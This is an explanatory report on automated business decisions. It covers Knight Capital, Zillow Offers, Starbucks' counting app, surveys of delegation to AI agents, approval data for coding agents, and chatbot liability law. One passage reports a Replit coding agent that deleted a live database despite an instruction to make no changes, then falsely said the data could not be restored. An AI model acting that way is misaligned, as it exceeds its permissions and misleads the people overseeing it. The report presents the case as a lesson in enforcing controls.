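Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges until the original was filled. The router followed fixed rules and did not learn from data.

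The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, investigated what went wrong at Knight on 1 August 2012. Its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the events back to 2003, when Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the old code. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check.

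When the market opened on 1 August, the reused setting triggered Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. The router made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes of trading, Knight lost over $460 million on unwanted positions in 154 stocks, which reached about $6.65 billion.

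Knight had some warning before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them.

Senior staff noticed the positions building up soon after the opening. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits it was supposed to help enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit. At $150 million a minute, the account would have passed that limit in about a second, but nothing connected the limit to the router.

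The technicians then suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. Staff were monitoring the system and could intervene, but they did not understand the problem and had no procedure for disconnecting the router while they investigated.

### Stop controls and loss limits

The SEC's market access rule already required US brokers to have better controls than this. They must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look mistaken or duplicated. They must also review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. In the first case under the rule, Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

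The reason for making such limits automatic is easiest to see by splitting up the delay:

loss ≈ loss per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes to stop).

At the average rate Knight lost money, stopping after one minute would have limited the loss to about $10 million, and stopping after five minutes to about $51 million. A better dashboard only helps people notice a problem sooner, while an automatic limit removes most of that delay and all of the time they would spend deciding what to do.

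Automatic stops sometimes halt a system that is working properly, which costs money. Suppose a broker's limit did this 20 times a year, at $100,000 each time. It would cost $2 million a year, so preventing one loss the size of Knight's every 230 years would cover the cost. The case for an automatic stop is weaker for a bakery's ordering software, which can't lose much in a morning. Stopping it completely would also leave the shelves empty, so a sensible stop would repeat last week's order until someone had looked at the problem.

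Companies also tend to guard only against the last accident. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk left test data in a live system and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight fixed that system without considering whether other systems could send mistaken orders. One of Knight's trading groups had a control that automatically shut down some strategies when they exceeded their limits, but the router had no similar control.

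A limit on losses works only if losses show up quickly. A trader can see the price of a share at once, but a company that buys a house may wait months to learn what the house is worth.

### How Zillow came to own too many houses

In 2018, Zillow, a US property website, started buying houses to renovate and resell, a business it called Zillow Offers. Its starting point for pricing a house was usually the Zestimate, an automated estimate of the home's current value. According to the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), filed by investors who sued the company, pricing experts adjusted that figure, and other models predicted how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime.

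Zillow planned to earn its money from fees and to make no more than about 2% on the resale itself, which left very little room for pricing errors. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the Zestimate's median error in 2021 was 6.9% for homes not listed for sale. Zillow's offers also drew on an inspection, so they should have been more accurate than that.

At first, Zillow had local estate agents price each house separately and a team in Seattle vet the offers. It cut back both steps to make offers faster. In early 2021, house prices rose more quickly than its models had forecast. Its offers were too low, and too few owners accepted them.

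In the second quarter, Zillow raised its offers. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024) summarises investors' allegations that purchasing managers added as much as 7% to the algorithm's price under Project Ketchup, a programme meant to help Zillow catch up with its rivals. The investors also allege that Zillow told them better pricing models and strong demand explained the jump in purchases.

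The market was turning by then. Redfin, a competitor, had started making more cautious offers in March. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). By early November it owned 9,800 homes and had agreed to buy another 8,200 (Fortune, 2021). At the third quarter's rate of sales, selling all 18,000 would have taken about a year and a half.

On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it had written down the value of its homes by about $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. It closed Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

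### Did the algorithm fail?

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices". The forecasts had been wrong, but in the spring they were too low, and a company that bids too low buys few houses and loses little money on them. Bloomberg Businessweek spoke to current and former employees, competitors and business partners, and concluded that the cause was how Zillow used its software rather than bad data or faulty code.

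The size of the loss is consistent with this. Zillow expected to lose 5% to 7% on the houses, and the managers' alleged additions went up to 7%. If the average addition was 3%, the additions would account for roughly half of the loss, and the rest would have to come from wrong forecasts and the cost of selling in a hurry. Both sides had a reason to prefer their own account. Investors needed to show that managers had hidden something, and an unpredictable market was a less embarrassing explanation for Barton than a deliberate decision to overpay.

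Zillow would have overpaid on average even with a good valuation model, because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose a third of offers are 7% too high, a third are right and a third are 7% too low, and that owners accept 90%, 60% and 30% of them respectively. The average offer is right, but Zillow pays an average of 2.3% too much for the houses it buys, which is more than its target margin.

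Zillow's public evidence of accuracy could not show this because it came from houses the company did not buy. In February 2021, its chief analytics officer said that when owners turned down an offer, their homes sold for within 1% of it.

A high acceptance rate was therefore a warning sign. An anonymous employee in southern California, quoted in Inman's *Zillow raced to catch up with Opendoor in a secret initiative* (2021), said that Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, while executives wanted 50% to 60%. This is only one person's account, but the national figures for purchases and sales are consistent with it.

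Renovation was a separate problem. The investors allege that Zillow cut contractors' rates and gave them less work per house, and that many contractors turned down its jobs as a result. In Bloomberg Businessweek's analysis, the median time between buying and selling a house rose from about 50 days in March to 84 in October. Each extra week added interest, tax and insurance costs and exposed Zillow to a fall in prices.

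Most plausibly, the models missed a sudden rise in prices, managers overcorrected, and nobody slowed the buying when the houses stopped selling. People, not software, had chosen to measure success by the number of homes bought, and they overrode the algorithm in ways that raised that number. A cap on unsold houses, such as six months' worth of sales, would have stopped the purchases without a price forecast.

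Zillow agreed in October 2026 to pay $212.5 million to settle the investors' claim that it had misled them, according to *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit* (Bishop, 2026). The court still has to approve the deal, and the allegations about Project Ketchup have not gone to trial.

### Starbucks' milk counts

In September 2025, Starbucks gave its North American stores an app called Automated Counting, made by the start-up NomadGo. Staff held a tablet up to the shelves and the app counted the milk, syrup and other supplies, but it did not buy any. GeekWire's *Starbucks scrapped an AI inventory tool* reports that 11,300 stores received the app, which was meant to cut an hour's work to 10 or 12 minutes.

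NomadGo advertised 99% accuracy, a figure that came from controlled tests. If that meant the app counted each product correctly 99% of the time, a store with 100 products would get a completely correct count only about 37% of the time. In real stores, reflections in shiny fridges could double the milk count, and a lost Wi-Fi connection could erase a count halfway through.

New packaging changed what the app had to recognise several times a year. When Starbucks introduced holiday cups, NomadGo needed up to six weeks to retrain the app, and its developers sometimes learned of a new design only after it had reached the shelves. A design sold for eight weeks could therefore be on sale for six of them before the app recognised it.

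In January 2026, ten café workers and managers told Cunningham, for the Reuters report *Inside Starbucks' supply struggles*, that Starbucks' counting app often confused similar types of milk or missed items altogether. Starbucks' own promotional video shows it overlooking a bottle of peppermint syrup. Carl Addison, a shift supervisor, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*, that the app "got less accurate over time". The word "agent" in that headline is misleading because the app only counted stock, but deliveries depended on its counts, so when it overcounted an item, the store received too little.

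Starbucks told Reuters that the app had improved the availability of products, but didn't say by how much. It informed NomadGo on 3 April that it was dropping the app but didn't tell its baristas until 18 May, so they kept using it for six more weeks. Cunningham reported that Starbucks said in May it wanted to standardise how stores count. By July, Starbucks was telling GeekWire that the tool "fell short". *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale* (Stanciuc, 2026) credits the fuller story to a Fast Company investigation that drew on accounts from dozens of employees and from NomadGo.

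Counting stock by hand will not necessarily keep shelves full. In early 2024, fewer than a third of deliveries to Starbucks' distribution centres were complete and on time, two former employees told Cunningham. An earlier program that predicted sales and recommended orders had tended to recommend too little. Starbucks scaled it back shortly before its autumn 2025 promotion, and stores across the US then received far more food than they could sell. One barista threw away three rubbish bags of food in a night. The promotion may have caused some of the excess, so this is a poor comparison of people and software, but it shows that the alternative to a faulty system can also fail.

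### An agent that ignored a freeze

AI agents can also do things their users have forbidden. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes without permission. It deleted the application's live database anyway and wrongly reported that he could not restore the data, which he then did. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate live databases from those used for development.

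Lemkin had told the agent to ask before acting, but the agent could still act without approval. The $2 million limit on Knight's account had the same weakness, because people were expected to observe it but nothing enforced it. Such a control has to be outside the system it restrains, for example in a database that rejects the agent's command until a person enters a password.

### Pricing that can cope with a sudden change

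Automated pricing can also handle a sudden change better than a fixed price. Suppose a taxi company's software raises fares when too few drivers are available. A concert ends, and 400 people want a ride where only 100 drivers are nearby. At the usual fare, 300 of them get no ride. If the software doubles the fare, perhaps 200 people decide to walk or wait and another 100 drivers arrive, so everyone who still wants a ride gets one.

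These invented figures make the software look slightly better than it is, because they do not count the 200 people who gave up as failures. But the software has a real advantage, since it does not have to predict the concert. It tracks requests and drivers minute by minute, so if a fare is too high at 10:30, it can lower it by 10:40, whereas Zillow was committed to each price for months.

A concert is also a short, familiar kind of disruption. Software that handles one might still fail if, for instance, half of the drivers left for a rival.

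### What case reports leave out

The failures at Knight, Zillow and Starbucks became public because Knight's trades moved the prices of dozens of stocks, Zillow had to report its write-down to shareholders, and Starbucks' baristas talked to journalists. A private company whose software overpays for inventory may tell nobody, and a system that works well for ten years rarely makes the news.

This makes it impossible to work out failure rates from reports. Suppose software and human managers each make 20 expensive pricing mistakes a year, and newspapers cover half of the software's mistakes but a tenth of the managers'. Readers will see ten stories about software and two about managers, and may conclude that software makes five times as many mistakes. Reports could also understate software's share of the mistakes, if companies find it easier to hide a bad model than a bad manager.

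Hindsight can also make Knight's 97 unread emails look like a more obvious warning than they were. Many companies have inboxes full of automatic error messages that nobody reads, and most of them do not suffer a loss like Knight's $460 million. To find out how much unread warnings matter, an investigator would need to look at companies that ignored them and came to no harm.

There is also no record of what people alone would have done. No human team could have routed Knight's normal volume of orders, so the realistic alternative was a smaller business or the same router with a working limit. Redfin's caution suggests that a company in Zillow's market could have seen the danger, but Redfin had different managers and ambitions. Zillow could have learned more by having its original pricing experts value a random sample of houses without seeing the algorithm's figure, then comparing both valuations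 with the eventual sale prices.

Case reports are better at showing how a failure happened and which control would have stopped it than at showing how common such failures are. For example, a second technician could have caught Knight's missing code. Smaller incidents, such as Knight's $7.5 million loss ten months earlier, are more numerous and can be just as informative, but companies seldom publish them.

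## Surveys and usage records of how much companies delegate

Companies rarely publish how many decisions their software makes alone. Most figures come from surveys of executives, who may not know the true number. Records of how people use AI agents are better evidence, but they come mostly from software development.

### Executives' estimates

IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026) is one of the few surveys with direct questions about decisions. IBM, which sells AI systems and consulting, conducted it with the research firm Oxford Economics between February and April 2026. The 2,000 chief executives surveyed estimated that AI makes 25% of operational decisions without human intervention, and expected that share to reach 48% by 2030. IBM's examples of such decisions are price updates, stock allocation, the rerouting of shipments and automatic repairs to computer systems.

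It is unclear what the 25% is a share of. The study applies it to all operational decisions, but the press release from IBM (2026) refers only to those "where consistency and guardrails can be codified". If a company made 1,000 operational decisions a day and could write rules for 400 of them, AI would make 250 on its own under the broader reading and 100 under the narrower one. Few chief executives are likely to have counted such decisions, and some may have included old fixed-rule software while others left it out.

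The forecast for 2030 deserves little weight. In 2024, nearly half of the chief executives in IBM's survey expected generative AI to be used mainly for growth by 2026. In 2026, only 10% said this had happened, although IBM had changed the question to cover AI agents.

Executives may also underestimate how much their companies already delegate to automated systems. In another IBM survey, 70% of 2,000 technology chiefs said that teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track (Georgia CEO, *New IBM Study Finds CIOs & CTOs Face Growing AI Control Gap*, 2026).

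Steele (2026), in *88% of enterprises now use or test AI agents*, reports a September 2026 survey of 513 managers at large US organisations, conducted for Zapier, which sells automation software. Agents were in regular use at 71% of the organisations and on trial at another 17%. But only 30% of managers whose organisations used agents said the agents completed more than 60% of their tasks without a person.

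When an agent doesn't finish a task alone, a person isn't necessarily approving its work, because the agent may have got stuck and needed help. The most common uses were summarising documents and extracting data, which involve few business decisions. Agents finished more work alone at organisations that had built most of them into larger automated workflows. However, Zapier sells such workflows, and organisations may have connected the agents that already worked well.

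### Banks and the meaning of autonomy

Two UK regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, ran a survey without a vendor's involvement (*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, 2026). According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 80% of the firms that responded had deployed AI agents, mostly to recommend actions to people who then decided. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned uses.

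The detailed findings come from 105 firms, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), so the 2% of firms reporting full autonomy amounts to about two firms. Ten of the survey's respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported, so the share of firms is a poor guide to the share of decisions. The regulators' previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), also put full autonomy at 2%, but as a share of AI uses, so the two figures can't show whether autonomy has grown.

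By contrast, CIO Dive reports that a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found in June 2026 that 93% of financial firms with AI agents gave them autonomy. The two surveys covered different firms, but much of the gap is probably because "autonomy" can mean anything from sorting emails to granting loans without human involvement. Firms also have a reason to emphasise human control when their regulator surveys them.

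The regulators' 2% figure covers only AI agents. Simpler software, such as Knight Capital's order router, also trades without human approval, so a low figure for agents doesn't mean people approve most trades.

### Trust and advice

Some widely quoted polls measure opinions instead of delegation. The two can differ, since a company can use an agent it distrusts or trust one it has not yet bought. In July 2025, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders in a study sponsored by the automation company Workato and Amazon Web Services. Fortune (2025) reports that only 6% fully trusted AI agents to run core business processes alone, while 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks.

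Dataiku (2025), which sells AI software, commissioned a Harris Poll of 500 chief executives. Of these, 94% agreed that an AI agent could give "equal or better counsel on business decisions than a human board member". A chief executive could agree because of one weak director and still value all the others. The question was also about advice, and a chief executive who takes an agent's advice still makes the decision. The poll is evidence only of attitudes, and it was conducted before the experiment in which assessors rated an AI board above human ones.

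Confidence in letting agents act is much lower. *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job*, a later Dataiku poll of 900 chief executives, found that the share confident about deploying agents at scale had fallen from 41% to 31%.

### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from late 2025 and early 2026, including some from the coding agent Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. New users let it take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

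Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of continuous work) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving actions beforehand to monitoring them.

That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who disliked the agent may have stopped before reaching 750 sessions, which would leave the more trusting users in the data. Interruptions also don't always mean that the user caught a mistake. In about 32% of them, users supplied missing technical information or corrections, while 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

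Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built. A tool call is a single use of a tool, for example to run a program or send a message. A Claude model classified each one:

- 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. This is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.
- 87% of calls on the simplest tasks appeared to involve a person, but only 67% on complex ones.
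- 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

If 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would take about eight irreversible actions a day. Anthropic's averages don't show whether a person approved such actions. Anthropic also judged each call separately, so the figure leaves out reversible actions that together have a lasting effect, such as daily discounts that teach customers to wait for a lower price.

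Software engineering accounted for almost half of the calls, while finance, sales and e-commerce each made up no more than a few per cent. Anthropic could not tell real actions from tests or see whether someone checked the work later, so the figures give little idea of how often an agent changes a shop's prices without approval.

### Approval on paper

Newer records show that requiring prior approval can provide little oversight. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. The 97% could reflect harmless requests, but in Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command. This suggests that people were approving requests without properly checking them, although the testers were not working on their own projects.

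Many users had also turned off some or all approval requests. About 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips these requests, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about certain types of command. By default, Claude Code asked for approval first, so a manager who knew only the default would have been wrong about at least a quarter of the sessions.

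Constant approval requests were pushing engineers at Gusto, an Anthropic customer, towards bypassing the checks entirely, so the company adopted "auto mode", in which another automated system checks each action and blocks risky ones. That system has blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May 2026.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscriptions, though not yet for large organisations. Companies that never changed a setting may therefore have moved from prior approval to an automated check. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this default, since it reports that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more code changes.

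### A company that ordered a doubling of output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of delegation inside one company. It follows 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their productivity within a year. Productivity meant the number of each engineer's pull requests (proposed code changes) that were merged into the company's software per month.

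The company met the target after ten months. By then, AI had written about 90% of the changes, and the number of reviewers had grown much more slowly than the number of changes.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by software | 19% | 84% |

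The percentages understate the change, because the company handled about 310 pull requests in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025. On that scale, the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, so reviewers were doing more work. But the number that no person had reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. Software checked most of these, and at most 16% of all pull requests in April 2026 had neither human nor software review.

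He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month and found that those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review. The growing volume seems to have reduced human review of all code, whether or not AI wrote it. Late in the study, the company began to let software approve some changes automatically.

AI probably did not cause the whole doubling. When He and colleagues compared developers before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for company-wide changes, their main estimate was a gain of about 46%. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates that could be due to chance. The company provided AI tools without spending limits, so other companies may gain less.

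Public software projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared once the analysis weighted contributors appropriately. For accounts that run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. People reviewed only about 50% of these accounts' changes in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so agents can explain only part of the difference.

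### What reversions miss

Quality did not obviously fall with less human review at the company that doubled its output. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers who had just submitted an AI-written change were also not disproportionately likely to submit a bug fix within the next 7 or 14 days. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and it may mean that many of the old reviews achieved little.

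However, He and colleagues call these measures "short-horizon proxies". Developers reverse a change only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and can still remove the change easily. After a few months, other code depends on the change, so developers are more likely to patch it than reverse it. They may never reverse code that works but nobody understands, even if it slows every later change.

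A 14-day check can miss many defects. Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of AI-written changes contain an extra defect, and that half of these defects are found within six months, at a steady rate. Only about 5% of them would appear within 14 days, raising the share of changes followed by a fix by about 0.2 percentage points. He and colleagues measured a larger difference over 14 days, 0.6 points, and still could not distinguish it from chance. The study covered roughly 59,000 AI-written changes, so about 2,400 extra defects could exist without affecting the result.

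The study also ended soon after the largest increase in AI-written code, which followed the release of a new Claude model in November 2025. Much of that code was less than six months old at that point. To look for damage that takes longer to appear, the company could ask experienced developers to thoroughly review a random sample of the changes that no person had checked, then compare the repair costs of reviewed and unreviewed code a year later.

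## Legal responsibility for automated business decisions

A shop is normally responsible for a price that its sales assistant misquotes, because the law treats what employees do at work as the employer's own conduct. Software is not an employee, but courts have mostly rejected some companies' argument that they are not responsible for a statement or decision that no person made. Some laws also require companies to involve a person, but only in certain decisions about individuals.

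### An airline's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket, but it linked to a page that ruled this out. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within a week. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

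In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, so the airline was as responsible for it as for any other page.

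The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customers a duty of care, that the statement was misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (His own figures give damages of C$670.88, so two slips in his arithmetic seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.)

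The decision is famous but has little authority. Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal, and Air Canada provided no evidence of how the chatbot worked. Negligence requires carelessness, so an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won.

### A clinic that blamed the algorithm

A German court considered a more careful version of the argument in May 2026. Aesthetify, which offers beauty treatments, had a chatbot on its website. When someone asked whether the two doctors who run the company were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot wrongly answered yes. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued the company.

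Aesthetify argued that its chatbot generated answers autonomously from statistical probabilities, without any human decision. It added that an outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's own, accurate texts. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm accepted that no person had decided on the individual answers, but still treated them as Aesthetify's own conduct because the company had put the chatbot into operation and could control it. After the complaint, Aesthetify had stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a filter for the German word for a specialist doctor.

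Nearly every company could meet that test of control, since it is easy to block a mistake once someone points it out. The court therefore also considered whether Aesthetify should have prevented the mistake in advance. It concluded that a careful clinic would have expected patients to ask about its doctors' qualifications. It left open whether a company is responsible for errors a user provokes with leading questions. That question would matter for the tricks customers played on Andon Labs' vending agents.

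The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims and to pay the association €260, and threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each further violation. The order is against the doctors' company, although DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the doctors themselves as liable. The doctors could go to prison if the company broke the order. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

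According to DLA Piper, a 2025 California law called AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was partly to blame.

### Purchases by an agent

AI agents also buy things, which raises the question of whose act the purchase is. In August 2026, a US federal appeals court ruled on an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. The assistant is part of Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to click. Amazon had tried to block it and then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law.

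Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that Amazon had to show that Perplexity itself had accessed Amazon's computers. The court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed because it is the user who accesses the site with the assistant's help. The law concerns access by a person, and a tool is not a person, "[h]owever advanced it is". The court therefore cancelled a preliminary order that had stopped Perplexity from letting its users' assistants access Amazon's shop.

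The same reasoning would probably make a company responsible for visiting a supplier's website through such an assistant. But the ruling depended on the browser running on the user's own machine, so a court might decide differently if an agent runs on its maker's servers and contacts the shop directly. The judges also said they were not setting general rules for AI agents, and they did not decide who pays for a mistaken order.

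Legal responsibility for automated business decisions is mainly a matter of contract law. *Artificial acceptance*, by the UK law firm Cripps, argues that an AI system can't be an agent in the legal sense because it has no legal identity. It is an instrument, and whoever uses it is bound by the terms it accepts. On this view, a café has to pay for 120 eggs that its AI manager orders by mistake.

A seller's position depends more on what customers could reasonably believe. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies the legal distinction between actual authority (what a company allows its representative to do) and apparent authority (what it leads customers to think the representative may do). A company that puts a chatbot in charge of customer service and tells it never to give more than 10% off might still have to honour a 20% discount, because customers can't see the instruction. A customer who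 accepts a chatbot's offer of a car for $1 would have a much weaker case.

### Hiring and dismissal

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminated against them by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only supplied software. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the court let the case continue because employers had plausibly delegated the job of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday, which could make it their agent. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed a collective action (Chang, *Algorithm as Agent*, 2026). Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* (2026) says the group could include millions of applicants.

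A further order in June 2026 concerned California's employment law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that Workday wanted its liability to depend on whether its customers were liable. The judge rejected this because, under that law, a business that carries out regulated activities for an employer is directly liable for its own part in them. The applicants may therefore be able to sue both the vendor and the employer.

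No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated. These rulings only allow the applicants to try to prove that it did. But they make it harder for the employer to blame the software and for the vendor to blame the employer.

Taking an AI's advice is no defence either. In 2021, the South Korean company Krafton bought a video game studio for $500 million, plus up to $250 million more if the studio's games sold well. It promised to dismiss the studio's three leaders only for specified kinds of misconduct. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), Krafton's chief executive feared that the contract was too generous and used an AI chatbot to plan a "takeover". Krafton then dismissed all three leaders. The court found that it had no valid cause, reinstated the studio's chief executive and gave the studio more time to earn the extra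 payment. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that what executives type into such tools can become evidence, so someone who asks a chatbot for a strategy may leave a better record of their reasons than someone who discusses it with a colleague.

### When the law requires a person

The rulings so far concern who is responsible after something has gone wrong, but other laws are meant to keep a person involved beforehand. The most influential is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as a refused loan or a rejected job application.

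Under the exceptions in Article 22, a company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The GDPR therefore often provides for human review on request after the decision instead of prior approval.

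A company might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by splitting a decision between two companies. In the SCHUFA case, a German lender refused someone a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender decided. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could not hold either company to Article 22. The lender could point to an employee who had signed the refusal but could not explain the score, while SCHUFA could explain the score but would say that it had decided nothing.

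The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that scores job applicants. However, the court did not say how strongly the lender has to rely on a score. A recruiter who rejects nearly everyone below 60 points clearly relies on the score enough, but it is less clear whether a recruiter who rejects 70% of them does.

The EU's AI Act instead regulates listed "high-risk" uses. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires companies using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve every decision, so monitoring can be enough.

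These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act shortly beforehand. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to specify in detail what counts as compliance.

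The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, then loosened it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies now need one of the three exceptions only if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health data. They must still tell people about the decision and let them contest it and ask for human intervention. Under the act, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful" human involvement, so a decision that receives only token approval still qualifies.

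California's privacy regulator has written rules for companies that use software to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions. They apply to existing uses from 1 January 2027. Human involvement counts only if the person can interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Companies must give notice and must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human reviewer. Hiring software can be exempt from the opt-out and appeal requirements if it works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

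| Rule | Business decisions covered | Role of a person |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with serious effects on an individual, such as refusing a loan | Ban with exceptions, usually with review on request |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | Listed uses, including hiring, promotion, dismissal and personal credit scoring | Trained overseers who can override and stop the system |
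| UK act of 2025 | Much the same as the GDPR | Automation generally allowed, with review on request |
| California's privacy rules (from January 2027) | Employment, lending, housing, education and healthcare | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions |

None of these rules covers a stock order, a shelf price that is the same for everyone, the choice of a wholesaler or the decision to build a battery factory, because none of these decisions is about an individual. A personalised price could fall under Article 22 if it was high enough to stop somebody from buying, according to guidance from European data protection authorities. Other laws still apply to decisions outside these rules. For example, competition law restricts price-fixing by software, and US brokers need automatic limits on their orders. But a company may generally let software order stock, or even choose its strategy, without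 human review.

The rules therefore depend on how a decision affects individuals rather than how much the company has at stake. The law requires more human involvement when software rejects one applicant for a weekend job than when it commits €500 million to a new factory. That is reasonable if the purpose is to protect people who had no say in how the company chose its software, since shareholders can at least replace the board.

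### What directors must supervise

For large commitments, the main legal safeguard is the duty of directors to supervise the company. Directors may delegate tasks, but they must still supervise how others carry them out. The English High Court held this in 1999 when it disqualified some of the directors of Barings, a bank that collapsed because of a single trader's hidden losses. The principle does not depend on whether directors delegate a task to a person or to an automated system.

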